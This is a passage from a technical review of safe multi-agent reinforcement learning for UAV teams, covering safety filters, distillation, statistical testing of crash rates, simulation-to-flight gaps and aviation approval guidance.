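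A second experiment, in which eight simulated cars crossed a road junction, is closer to the separation problem. This time the results include collisions during training. MADDPG averaged 8.3 collisions, MACPO 2.1 and TRIDENT none. A learner with a hand-designed shield also had none, but it earned a reward of 39.8, compared with 47.8 for TRIDENT.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how much room is left before a limit. For two UAVs it can be the distance between them minus the minimum separation:

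$$h = \lVert p_1 - p_2\rVert - d_{\min}.$$

The barrier condition lets the UAVs use up only a fraction $a$ of the remaining room in each step:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-a)\,h_t.$$

Suppose the UAVs are 3 metres apart, the minimum is 1 metre, and the decay limit $a$ is 20%. They have 2 metres of room, so they may move closer by at most 20% of that, or 0.4 metres, in the next step. If they do, they are 2.6 metres apart with 1.6 metres of room, and may move closer by at most another 0.32 metres. After ten such steps they are still 1.21 metres apart. The distance they may move gets smaller each time, so they never reach the 1-metre minimum.

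The learner proposes a movement for each UAV, and a safety filter corrects these commands by selecting the movements that meet this condition with the smallest total squared change. If two UAVs are flying toward each other at 0.3 metres per step, the gap between them would shrink by 0.6 metres per step, so the filter slows each to 0.2. If one UAV is hovering at a target while the other approaches at 0.6 metres per step, the filter still divides the correction equally. The approaching UAV slows to 0.5 metres per step and the hovering one backs away at 0.1, which might make it miss the target. A designer can avoid this by giving a higher weight to changes in the hovering UAV's command.

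Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured how long a joint filter takes to compute. The filter needs every UAV's position and proposed command, and it has one constraint for each pair of UAVs, or 190 for a team of twenty. The calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three simulated drones and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty. The time for twenty is about a third of the 50 milliseconds between commands, and it doesn't include the time needed for radio messages.

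The UAVs can also each take half the responsibility for staying apart. In the first example, each may then move up to 0.2 metres closer, and neither has to know what the other will do. This fails if the neighbour doesn't follow the same rule. If a UAV from another operator approaches at 0.5 metres per step, it exceeds the limit on its own, and the UAV with a filter would have to retreat by at least 0.1 metres.

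The condition on distance also assumes that a UAV can change its speed instantly. In the simulations by Gadipudi and colleagues, each drone flies at up to 2 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Two drones flying head-on at full speed need a combined 0.67 metres to stop. If they are 1.5 metres apart when the filter starts to act, even full braking leaves them 0.83 metres apart, which is less than a 1-metre minimum.

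For aircraft with momentum, the filter therefore has to limit the closing speed earlier:

$$\psi = \dot h + \alpha_1 h \ge 0, \qquad \dot\psi + \alpha_2\psi \ge 0.$$

Gadipudi and colleagues set $\alpha_1$ to 2 per second, so the closing speed in metres per second may be at most twice the remaining room in metres. Two drones approaching each other at full speed close at 4 metres per second, which the rule allows until they are 3 metres apart. From there, each drone must brake at 4 metres per second squared to obey the rule, which it can do. The second inequality makes the drones start slowing before they reach the speed limit.

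Checking the condition only at discrete steps can let UAVs get slightly closer than intended between checks. When the researchers simulated a difficult sideways approach, clearance fell 8 to 10 centimetres short, using up nearly all of the 10-centimetre margin they had added. A real UAV would also need a margin for errors in measured position.

### Predictive filters and backup trajectories

A predictive filter plans several steps ahead instead of one. It searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the learner's proposal, keeps the UAVs apart throughout, and ends in a safe state, such as every UAV hovering. The UAVs carry out the first command, and the filter searches again. If the new search finds nothing, the UAVs can follow the rest of the previous sequence, which is still safe as long as the model is accurate and nothing unexpected has entered the area.

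Looking ahead lets the filter steer a UAV away early instead of braking it late, but it makes the search larger. With twenty UAVs, looking ten steps ahead gives 1,900 separation constraints, compared with 190 for a single step. The filter also needs the future positions of neighbouring aircraft. UAVs in the same team can broadcast their planned paths, but for other aircraft the filter has to predict a path or allow for every movement they could make.

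Switching to a backup trajectory needs less computation because it only requires checking whether a command leaves enough room for a prepared manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover. It works like iCCA's risk check, but over fractions of a second.

The two drones in the example close at 4 metres per second, must stay at least 1 metre apart and receive a new command every 0.05 seconds. At 1.9 metres apart, one more step at full speed brings them to 1.7 metres. Braking then takes 0.67 metres and leaves 1.03, so the system accepts the command. At 1.7 metres, another full-speed step would leave only 0.83 metres after braking, so both drones brake at once and stop 1.03 metres apart. The barrier condition above would already have slowed them to 1.4 metres per second by the time they were 1.7 metres apart. The backup method lets drones fly normally for longer, then interrupts them abruptly.

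It also relies heavily on the backup working as planned. A 0.1-second delay before the brakes take effect would reduce the gap by another 0.4 metres, leaving the drones 0.63 metres apart. A fixed-wing UAV can't hover, so its backup would have to be a turn or a holding circle that stays clear of the other UAVs' backup paths.

| Method | How the UAVs move | What they sense | What neighbours do |
|---|---|---|---|
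| Constraint multipliers | Much as in the simulator | The same information as in training | Behave as they did in training |
| Barrier function | Can brake as hard as the model assumes | Positions nearby, and velocities if momentum matters | Share the correction or follow a joint filter |
| Predictive filter | Follow the model for several steps | Current positions and velocities | Follow announced paths or stay within predicted bounds |
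| Backup trajectory | Can carry out the backup without extra delay | Positions and velocities, with bounded errors | Have backups that don't conflict |

### Learned choices above a barrier filter

A barrier filter can leave UAVs deadlocked because it doesn't decide which should go first. If two UAVs enter a narrow corridor between buildings from opposite ends, the filter slows them to a stop just over a metre apart, and they can stay there until one runs low on fuel.

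A hierarchical method gives that choice to a learner, which picks a manoeuvre for each UAV every few seconds, such as entering the corridor, waiting outside or taking a longer route. A controller with a barrier filter converts the manoeuvre into commands many times a second. The reward for each choice includes everything that happens until the next one, so if entering an occupied corridor leads to a stand-off that burns four units of fuel, that choice loses four points of value. The learner can therefore discover from the lost time and fuel that waiting is better, without losing any aircraft.

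At this level, the filter protects exploration only from collisions, and only while it has a safe command available. The learner could still choose the longer route without enough fuel to complete it, so the fuel check on assignments must also cover these choices.

### The formation study

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) reports the largest test discussed here. Simulated drones, usually 34 of them, took off from a launch pad and spread out to form a picture, with unreliable radio and no central computer. They chose their positions by a method modelled on ant trails, in which a drone's claim to a position fades unless the drone keeps renewing it, so the claims of crashed drones disappear. The method does not use reinforcement learning, so the study provides evidence about filters and allocation but not about safe learning.

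The filter is related to the barrier filter. It draws a line halfway between each pair of nearby drones and keeps each drone on its own side, with a buffer for its body and for random movement. At the normal noise level, the buffer is 1.14 drone radii. Two drones 4 radii apart may then each move up to 0.86 radii toward the other, leaving their planned positions 2.28 radii apart. Noise can move each drone at most 0.14 radii closer, which leaves them 2 radii apart, the distance at which they touch. Each drone can compute its limit from its neighbours' positions without knowing their plans.

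Horaira first ran the simulation with and without the filter, using four allocation methods and three levels of noise. All 720 runs without the filter had collisions, while none of the 720 with it did. The test was extreme, though, because dozens of UAVs had to leave one launch pad and settle close together. Two UAVs on a large map would collide far less often without a filter.

Across all experiments, Horaira's controller ran 21,088 times with the filter on, and drones overlapped in five of those runs. Each overlap lasted one or two time steps and was less than 1% of a drone's diameter. Four of the five happened in jams among 150 or 300 drones. The fifth involved 34 drones at four times the normal noise.

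Getting into formation took 14 to 23% longer with the filter. At normal difficulty, the median time rose from 89 to 104 steps. Real drones couldn't rely on the faster time, because the simulated drones without a filter kept flying after they collided. If a UAV's route needs six units of fuel on a clear path and the filter adds 23%, the route needs 7.4, and a UAV that set out with seven won't get home. So a planner, or a simulator that trains a learner, should use flight times measured with the filter on.

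The simulation was two-dimensional, with no wind or battery limits. The drones knew their neighbours' positions exactly and could stop or turn instantly. Real drones have momentum, so the same filter could let two of them approach each other too fast to stop in time.

### When no safe command exists

Horaira proves that the drones can't collide as long as each one has at least one safe position within reach. When drones are crowded together, there may be none. Suppose a drone has a neighbour on either side, each 2.1 radii away. Noise can bring them that close even if every drone follows the filter. The lines halfway between the drone and its two neighbours are 2.1 radii apart, but the drone needs 1.14 radii on each side, or 2.28 in total. No position satisfies both limits, including the one it is already in.

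The filter then chooses whichever of three options violates the limits least: staying put, moving to the best point it has found so far, or stepping away from the neighbours. It did this thousands of times in the four jams with overlaps. Barrier filters can have the same problem, as with the two drones that detect each other 1.5 metres apart at full speed. Gadipudi and colleagues let their filter exceed the limit in such states, at a high penalty, so that it always returns some command.

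More computing time won't help if no safe command exists. The team has to avoid the jam, which depends partly on how it assigns tasks. An auction-style allocator similar to CBBA, but with claims that never expire, led to overlaps in 46 of 4,262 runs, or 1.1%, compared with 0.02% for Horaira's own allocator. In the worst case, two drones overlapped by 17% of a diameter. The two allocators ran different mixes of experiments, so the rates are only roughly comparable. The overlaps probably happened because old claims blocked positions and left many drones waiting in the same place.

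A planner could reduce this risk by staggering take-offs, spreading out waiting points, and limiting how many UAVs it sends to one area at a time. Horaira also includes a rule that moves a drone sideways for 14 steps if another drone has blocked its progress for more than six. This can free two drones that are blocking each other, but it needs free space to the side, which may not exist in a dense jam.

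### Policies that depend on their filter

A filter that works well can prevent a learner from learning what is dangerous. Suppose the barrier condition lets two UAVs move at most 0.4 metres closer together. If the learner proposes 0.6 or 0.9 metres, the filter reduces the move to 0.4 and the reward is the same, so the reward doesn't train the learner to favour the smaller proposal. The learner also gets no experience of UAVs getting too close, because the filter keeps them apart.

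Gadipudi and colleagues tested this by training three simulated drones with a filter and then switching it off. With SAC, a common learning algorithm, all the drones reached their goals, but 98.3% of the test missions had a collision. The drones had relied almost entirely on the filter to stay apart. iCCA's actor-critic loop at the assignment level is less prone to this problem because it penalizes each proposal that its check rejects.

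Gadipudi and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. First, the learner updates its values from the corrected commands that the drones carried out, not from the commands it proposed. This change alone cut the collision rate to 8%. Second, distillation trains the policy to copy the filter. The training program generates situations in which drones are about to hit each other or an obstacle, computes the filter's response to each, and trains the policy to give the same response. No drone has to fly into these situations, and no collisions occurred in any training run.

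Copying errors don't build up over time, at least for drones that can change speed at once. If the policy never closes faster than the barrier condition allows by more than $\bar\nu$, then

$$h_t \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

at every step, where $\alpha$ sets how fast the remaining room may shrink. With $\alpha$ at 3 per second and an error of up to 0.3 metres per second, two drones can come at most 0.1 metres inside their safety margin. The margin between drones was 0.2 metres, so they wouldn't touch. For drones with momentum, the equivalent bound is too loose to rely on, and the researchers had to measure safety by experiment.

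In simulation, policies that sensed only nearby drones and obstacles flew 1,800 missions without a filter and had no collisions. The tests covered six settings with one or three drones. Because there were only 300 missions in each setting, the true collision rate in any one of them could still plausibly be as high as 1%. The policies also reached at least 93% of their goals. Under the same conditions, an earlier method that adds barrier penalties to the reward had collisions in up to 44% of missions.

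Policies trained with three drones controlled larger teams without further training, with no collisions in teams of up to eight. With twenty drones on random routes, 3.3% of missions had a collision. The collision rate in larger teams depended strongly on how much weight training gave to copying the filter. With sixteen drones crossing a circle, it was 36% at a weight of 10, 7% at the default of 50, and 1.3% at 100. None of the three versions had a collision with three drones, so a test at the original team size would not have revealed the difference.

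The flight tests used small Crazyflie drones in an arena less than four metres wide. Motion-capture cameras tracked the drones, and a laptop ran the policy and sent each drone its next position. The drones flew at half the simulated pace and all at the same height. Some early flights used virtual obstacles.

| Flights without a filter | Number | Flights with contact | Closest distance between centres in the others |
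|---|---|---|---|
| Three drones, full information | 8 | 0 | 18 cm |
| Three drones, local sensing | 8 | 1 | 19 cm |
| Five drones, local sensing | 2 | 0 | 20 cm |

The drones' propellers touch when the drones are 13 centimetres apart. The one contact happened when two drones met in a narrow gap between obstacles and the policy steered them toward each other, so the fault was in the policy, not in how accurately the drones followed it. One contact in 18 flights is compatible with a true contact rate anywhere from almost zero to 27%, and the two flights with five drones are far too few to judge the policy for a team of that size.

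There was little reason to remove the filter for teams this small. The laptop already had every drone's position, and the joint filter took only 0.3 milliseconds for three drones in simulation. Distillation is more useful when radio links are too slow or unreliable to gather those positions, or when the team is so large that the joint calculation takes too long. But drones flying distilled policies began to collide in the larger teams. An operator who can run a filter in flight should keep it on and use distillation to reduce how often it has to correct the policy.

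## Testing the system in simulation and in flight

The flights without a filter were too few to measure a low contact rate, and most tests of planner-learner hybrids are also too small to measure how often rare crashes happen. Many report only the average return and a crash rate after training. Deciding whether a drone team may fly requires a test designed for that decision.

### What to record

The log should record crashes during training separately from crashes after training, and lost UAVs separately from UAVs that landed late. It should include the return both with and without crash penalties, since a higher return can come from winning more targets or from crashing less often.

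Near-violations are more common than crashes, so testers can learn from them sooner. For each mission, testers can record the lowest spare fuel of any UAV and the shortest distance between any two UAVs. Suppose two systems each fly 100 missions without a crash. In the first, every UAV always has at least two units of spare fuel, but in the second, a UAV away from base has no spare fuel left at some point in 15 missions. In any of those 15 missions, one failed move on the way home would have caused the loss of an aircraft.

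The log also needs every action the learner proposed, its estimated risk, and the action the UAVs carried out. These records show how often the planner overrode the learner. To find out whether the overrides were justified, the tester can run a sample of accepted and rejected proposals many times each in the most accurate simulator available. The planner's risk check is too strict if most of the rejected proposals were within the risk limit, and it is missing a danger if many of the accepted ones were over it.

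Testers should report results for missions with faults separately. If 5% of missions have a radio failure and 40% of those end in a crash, radio failures add only two percentage points to the overall crash rate, which is easy to overlook. *United We Stand* (2024) notes that the main approaches to decentralised planning assume every agent stays available. When agents drop out, these methods perform far below the best possible and often never settle on a plan. Testers can therefore ground one UAV halfway through a mission, or cut its radio for several steps, and record whether the others get home and how many targets they miss.

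An operator who needs the whole team back should use the success rate per mission, because the rate per drone can be much higher. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that steers small drones between obstacles. With eight simulated drones on a straight course, 97.5% of the drones reached their goals without a collision, but all eight did so in only 88% of missions. With 24 drones, the rates were 88% per drone and 16% per mission.

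### Which systems to compare

A hybrid can beat a plain learner for several reasons, so a test should include versions that lack one part each.

| Compare the hybrid with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The planner alone | The total benefit of adding a learner and a risk check |
| The planner with the corrected model | What the learned policy adds once the planner has better numbers |
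| The learner with the same head start but no check | The effect of the risk check |
| The learner with the check but no planner | The effect of the planner's head start and fallback plan |

For anyone who already has a planner, the most important comparison is between the hybrid and the planner with the corrected model. If the hybrid learns that 5% of moves fail, the planner should use the same figure and keep a suitable fuel reserve. If the planner then does as well as the hybrid, the operator only has to measure the failure rate and doesn't need a learner that explores.

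There is some evidence that more accurate models alone can substantially reduce failures. In simulations by Ure and colleagues, ten UAVs learned models of failures and fuel use, and a planner made all the decisions. With a separate model for each UAV, the team had an average of 55.1 failures, compared with 90.2 when all UAVs shared one model. The planner achieved this partly by sending UAVs back to base 54% more often. The simulation repairs faulty sensors and motors when a UAV returns to base, so a failure need not mean a lost aircraft.

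The learner without a planner still needs a fallback for when the check rejects its proposal. A fixed rule, such as flying the shortest way home, would work. The check should use the same rule in its simulations, so that it tests the fallback the UAVs would follow.

Testing a system by removing one part at a time can give misleading results if the parts affect each other. Chiu and colleagues tested their policy with and without two training aids on a course where eight drones had to swap places. One aid was a penalty based on a barrier function, and the other was a memory in the critic, which scores the drones' actions during training.

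| Missions in which every drone succeeded | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| With barrier penalty | 48% | 34% |
| Without barrier penalty | 14% | 30% |

The barrier penalty adds 34 percentage points with the memory but only 4 without it. Each cell comes from about 50 missions, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the two effects differ by about 2.4 standard errors. A hybrid needs the same kind of test, with all four combinations of head start and risk check, because the effect of one may depend on the other.

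The best method can also depend on how much the aircraft differ. Ure and colleagues varied how far the UAVs departed from a common model. A single shared model gave the lowest mission cost when the differences were at most 5%, but separate models did much better when they were up to 20%. A test with identical simulated UAVs would therefore have pointed to the wrong method for a mixed fleet.

Every system should also be tried with the same number of settings. Suppose a researcher tries nine settings of a learner, all with a true crash rate of 20%, and flies 100 test missions with each. The best of the nine will typically show a crash rate of about 14% through luck alone. The researcher has to retest the chosen setting on new missions to avoid reporting that luck as an improvement.

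### How many missions a claim needs

A test without crashes doesn't show that the crash rate is zero. If a team flies $n$ independent missions and none ends in a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If 60 missions end without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is 4.9%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 missions without a crash, or about 4,740 if the test allows one crash.

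The tester has to choose between these two tests in advance. Suppose the plan is to accept the system if it flies 3,000 missions without a crash, but after a single crash to continue to 4,740 missions and accept it if there are no more crashes. A system with a true crash rate of exactly 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Each further extension would raise this chance.

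Comparing two systems takes even more missions when their crash rates are close. Suppose the planner crashes in 26% of missions and the hybrid in 20%, about the rates the MIT group measured. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each system has to fly

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\times0.23\times0.77}+0.84\sqrt{0.26\times0.74+0.20\times0.80}\Big)^2}{(0.26-0.20)^2} \approx 770$$

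missions. If the planner's crash rate is already known from 10,000 cheap simulations, about 400 missions with the hybrid are enough. The MIT group's adaptive system had 100 test missions, which gives only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference this large.

In a simulator, the tester needs fewer missions to compare the two systems if both face the same random conditions, such as the same gusts at the same times and places. Suppose both systems crash in 16% of these matched missions, only the planner crashes in another 10%, and only the hybrid crashes in another 4%. The overall crash rates are still 26% for the planner and 20% for the hybrid, but about 300 pairs of missions are now enough to detect the difference. The reduction is smaller if the two systems soon fly to different places and meet different gusts.

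Training adds another source of randomness, because the same algorithm can produce a safe policy in one run and a dangerous one in the next. Suppose half of all runs produce a policy that crashes in 5% of missions, and the other half produce one that crashes in 35%. A tester who trained one policy and flew 770 missions with it would measure a crash rate near 5% or near 35%, although the algorithm's average is 20%. If the tester instead trained 60 policies and flew 13 missions with each, the 780 missions would give about as much information on that average as 290 missions that each used a separately trained policy.

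The right test depends on the decision it will inform. A researcher comparing algorithms needs many training runs, with a few missions each, while an operator who will fly one particular policy needs many missions with that policy.

### Searching for failures

Random tests consist mostly of missions in which nothing goes wrong. For example, a UAV that is three edges from base with two spare units of fuel runs out on 0.12% of its flights home if each move fails 5% of the time. Estimating this risk with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 86,000 random simulated flights.

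Importance sampling finds the same answer with fewer flights by making failures common and then correcting for it. Suppose the simulator raises the failure rate to 40%. The UAV has fuel for five attempts and needs three to succeed, so it now runs out on 32% of flights. Each of these losses has to count for much less than one. A loss with three failed moves and two successful ones gets the weight

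$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.40}\right)^3\left(\frac{0.95}{0.60}\right)^2 = 0.0049.$$

Averaging these weights over all flights, counting each safe return as zero, again gives 0.12%. Reaching the same accuracy takes only about 310 flights. Each loss also gives the designer an example to study.

The method works well here because the designer knows what causes the loss. In a real mission, the cause may be a combination of events that the designer did not foresee, such as a late take-off, a gust at a crossing and a missed radio message. A search algorithm can look for such combinations by varying the disturbances and keeping those that bring the team closest to a violation. It needs a measure of closeness, such as the lowest spare fuel or the shortest distance between UAVs, because a record of "crash" or "no crash" does not show which of the safe runs came closest to a violation.

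Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning for this search. The learner controls the wind, faults and delays in the simulator, and earns points for causing a crash. It loses points for choosing unlikely disturbances, because otherwise it would cause crashes with extreme conditions such as hurricane winds. The method produces a list of the most plausible ways a UAV could crash.

A search of this kind doesn't measure how often crashes happen. It could find ten in an afternoon even if the true rate is one in a million, so the tester also needs random or correctly weighted missions to estimate the rate. Crashes may still be possible if the search finds none, because the algorithm may have tried the wrong missions. The search also can't find failures that the simulator can't produce. For example, it will miss a battery losing power in the cold if the simulator doesn't model how temperature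 affects batteries.

### What the published tests measured

| System | Performance measure | Safety measure | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCCA, fixed and adaptive | Return | Crash rate after training | Simulated UAVs |
| REDA | Total reward | Remaining battery charge | Simulated satellites |
| Learned proposals with coalitions | Combined mission cost | Distance between drones in flight | Simulation and four indoor drones |
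| Real-DRL | Course time and energy use | Falls, collisions and teacher takeovers | Simulation and a four-legged robot |
| Learned models with a planner (Ure and colleagues) | Mission cost | Failures and returns to base | Simulation, and one real UAV with nine simulated ones |

These measures can't be combined to rank the systems. Only iCCA has a crash rate for a drone team whose learner proposes the assignments, and that rate was measured in simulation after training. Neither system tested on real drones let a learner explore new assignments in flight. The coalition method's drone flights tested reassignment and path planning, while Ure and colleagues used learning to correct the planner's model.

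### What changes in the air

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap between simulation and reality as the difference in a policy's performance between the two, measured the same way in both. The gap can come from what the system senses, how its actions take effect, how the world responds, or a reward that leaves out something important. For example, most simulators let an action take effect at once, while real motors and computers add a delay.

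It takes many flights to measure how much a policy's success rate differs between simulation and reality. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of simulated missions and in 17 of 20 real ones, a measured gap of 10 percentage points. Because 17 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 62% to 97%, the true gap could be more than 30 points, or there could be none.

A continuous measure, such as distance from the planned path, gives more information per flight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compared five controllers on a single Crazyflie drone: four that used reinforcement learning and one classical design, LQI. The drone had to climb to half a metre, then to one metre, and return to half a metre. The researchers designed the controllers with a simplified model of vertical motion.

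| Controller | Rise time: simulation, flight | Squared height error: simulation, flight | Control effort: simulation, flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 0.23 s, 0.30 s | 0.83, 1.60 | 0.79, 4.40 |
| DDPG | 0.20 s, 0.64 s | 1.18, 2.06 | 0.66, 3.40 |
| TD3 | 0.25 s, 0.62 s | 1.20, 1.80 | 0.81, 2.60 |
| PPO | 0.30 s, 0.60 s | 2.32, 2.00 | 0.83, 2.70 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.21 s, 0.80 s | 1.52, 2.30 | 0.71, 2.90 |

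All five controllers responded more slowly in flight than in simulation, and their control effort rose three- to sixfold. The height error increased for four of them but decreased for PPO, which moved from last place in simulation to third in flight, while DDPG fell from second to fourth. A designer who chose a learned controller by its simulated error would have picked DDPG, although TD3 was better on the real drone.

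Agyei and colleagues write that another error measure, which gives more weight to late errors, rose by 35 to 60% for all the controllers. But in their tables, the change ranges from a fall of 8% for PPO to a rise of 61% for DDPG. These results cover only the height of one drone, so they don't measure how well a team's assignments would transfer. They do show that a mission planner can't assume the flight times from a simulator are right.

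Wind matters more for the assignment because it changes how far a drone can fly. Ure and colleagues hung fans from the ceiling of their laboratory and measured the current a drone drew from its battery. The current was about 17% higher under a fan, which would cut a ten-minute flight to about eight and a half minutes.

This 17% increase was more than the simulated wind allowed for. In the simulation, a healthy UAV's chance of using two units of fuel for an action instead of one rose from 5% in calm areas to 10% in windy ones, so average use rose from 1.05 to 1.10 units, or about 5%. The laboratory drone was directly under a fan, so 17% may be high for a whole mission. But a planner using the simulated figures would have underestimated fuel use for any UAV working in such a spot.

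*Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) describes outdoor tests in which one UAV made repeated flights from a ground vehicle, in winds of 12 to 24 kilometres per hour. The planner assumed that the UAV could fly for 100 seconds and allowed it 90. That 10% reserve covers a rise in power use of up to 11%. With the 17% rise from the fan test, the UAV could have flown for only about 85 seconds, five fewer than the planner allowed. The fan test used a different aircraft, so this doesn't mean the outdoor flights were unsafe, but it shows that wind can use up a 10% reserve.

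The same tests did not cover automatic landing, a difficult part of the mission. It had worked in simulation, but in these tests a person landed the UAV by hand on its small pad. A count of successful missions that includes hand landings is weak evidence of how often the full system would bring the UAV back.

### Flights with learned assignment

The best flight evidence for learning at the assignment level comes from the same MIT laboratory as iCCA. Its researchers built a station that changes a drone's battery automatically, because a test lasting hours would otherwise need a person to change batteries every few minutes. Toksoz, Michini and colleagues explain in *Automated Battery Management System for Enabling Multi-Agent Persistent Missions* that a drone that recharges on the ground flies only about 30% of the time. Their station swaps the battery without switching the drone off and recharges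 empty batteries meanwhile, which raised the share of time in use to more than 90%.

In *Distributed Multi-Agent Persistent Surveillance and Tracking With Health Management*, Redding, Toksoz and colleagues combined an automated battery station with planners that learned from observations during the mission. The planners used these observations to adjust parameters in their model, such as those for fuel use, rather than choosing assignments by trial and error, so no UAV had to try a dangerous action to learn.

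In *An automated battery management system to enable persistent missions*, Ure, Chowdhary and colleagues (2015) flew three UAVs on a three-hour mission. Each could fly for eight to ten minutes, and the mission required more than 100 battery swaps. The planner updated its model of battery health during the mission and used it to replan.

Three UAVs could spend at most 540 minutes in the air over three hours. With more than 100 battery swaps, the average flight lasted less than about five and a half minutes, well below the eight to ten that a battery allowed. The UAVs seem to have returned with a large reserve, which is reassuring but doesn't show how well the learned model works when batteries are low. Even if none of 100 flights ended in a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 3% per flight.

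The test with the largest team lasted an hour and used ten UAVs, nine of them simulated. The real one flew in the laboratory, where a fan produced a downward wind of about 5 metres per second over a small area. Ure and colleagues gave the planner no information about the wind. The UAVs had to learn from their own fuel use which places took more fuel to fly in, and the planner then called UAVs back from windy areas sooner and left the others out for longer. Over four runs, the mission cost fell as the model improved.

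This is good evidence that a team can correct its fuel model during a mission and benefit from it. It is weaker evidence about real teams, because one aircraft supplied all the real battery data and the other nine followed the simulator. It is also hard to tell how much of the fall in cost came from learning, because the published cost curve has no matching curve from flights with learning switched off, and the simulations compared only different ways of learning.

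### Flights with learned navigation

The six-drone flights by Chiu and colleagues test learned flight control with collision avoidance. A simple planner gives each drone a straight path to its goal, ignoring all obstacles. The learned policy then sets the thrust of the drone's four rotors to follow that path without hitting anything. The policy doesn't decide which drone goes where, so the flights can't show how well learned task assignment works.

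The flights were also demanding because the drones had no outside help with sensing or computing. Each Crazyflie carried short-range distance sensors, ran its policy on a single small processor, and received the positions and speeds of its two nearest neighbours by radio. By contrast, the filter-free flights by Gadipudi and colleagues relied on motion-capture cameras and a laptop.

Chiu and colleagues flew the drone team through six obstacle layouts indoors and tested it in various outdoor settings. They report "near zero" collision rates but not the number of flights and collisions, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the true rate. For example, if the drones had flown each of the six layouts ten times without a collision, the true rate could still be almost 5% per flight. The researchers list strong wind and moving obstacles among the conditions that might cause the policy to fail.

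In simulations of the straight course, all eight drones succeeded in 88% of missions with the researchers' policy, compared with 78% with the better of two existing planners. The researchers ran 50 missions with each, so the difference is only 1.3 standard errors and could be due to chance. Their policy does use much less computing and sensing, which for such small drones may matter more than a slightly higher success rate.

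They also tested slower radio links. With eight drones, reducing the updates from 50 to 5 per second left the mission success rate at 88% on the straight course. In the harder test, where the drones swap places, the rate fell from 51% to 49%. At 5 updates per second, two drones flying toward each other, each at half a metre per second, get 20 centimetres closer between messages, about twice the width of a drone. The small drop in success is encouraging, but a complete radio failure would leave a drone with old positions for much longer and needs a separate test.

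A combined system has to pass both kinds of test. The tester can first run the assignment method with a simple model of flight, then test navigation on fixed assignments, and finally run the two together. The combined test is essential because the navigation policy's detours use fuel that the assignment method may not have counted. If a drone runs out of fuel only in this test, the tester should be able to find the cause by comparing the planned and actual flight times in the log.

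### What approval would require

Testing alone can't show that a policy is safe if the policy keeps changing. Suppose a fleet flies 50 missions a day and its learner updates the policy every week. Each version flies only 350 missions, so even if none ends in a crash, the crash rate could still be 0.85%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take 60 days without a crash under the same policy.

*Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 47 experts, describes this problem for much larger fleets. It warns that traditional testing becomes infeasible for millions of drones whose models update continuously, especially since groups of drones can fail in ways that tests of one drone don't reveal. The report recommends proving the critical parts separately and monitoring the fleet in service, and estimates that the methods for this will take four to six years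 to develop.

Run-time assurance can already do part of this. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes it for aircraft systems with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. As in Real-DRL, a monitor and a switch transfer control from the complex function, such as a learned policy, to a simpler recovery function when the aircraft approaches a limit. The developer has to show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function are reliable, but not that the learned policy is.

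iCCA has a similar layout, but its parts would not qualify as tested. The aggressive version of CBBA crashed in 26% of missions when moves could fail, so it could not serve as a recovery function. A better choice would be a fixed rule that sends each UAV home by the shortest safe route, with a monitor that measures spare fuel directly from the battery.

The designer can test this recovery function on its own. If 5% of moves fail and the monitor sends a UAV home from three edges out with three spare units of fuel, the chance of running out is about 0.009%. That system would have a 77% chance of completing 3,000 test flights without a loss. With two spare units, the risk is 0.12%, which exceeds a 0.1% limit. The results stay valid when the learned policy changes, as long as the monitor always acts before the UAV has too little fuel to return. Keeping UAVs apart requires its own monitor and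 recovery manoeuvre, because flying home doesn't prevent a collision on the way.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in March 2024 that covers models whose training ends before approval, but not models that continue to learn in service. It leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and calls for different ways of assuring their safety.

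A developer who wants approval under either approach would do best to stop the learning before flight. The drones can still collect data in service, which the developer can use to train a new version on the ground. That version has to go through the tests again before it replaces the approved policy.
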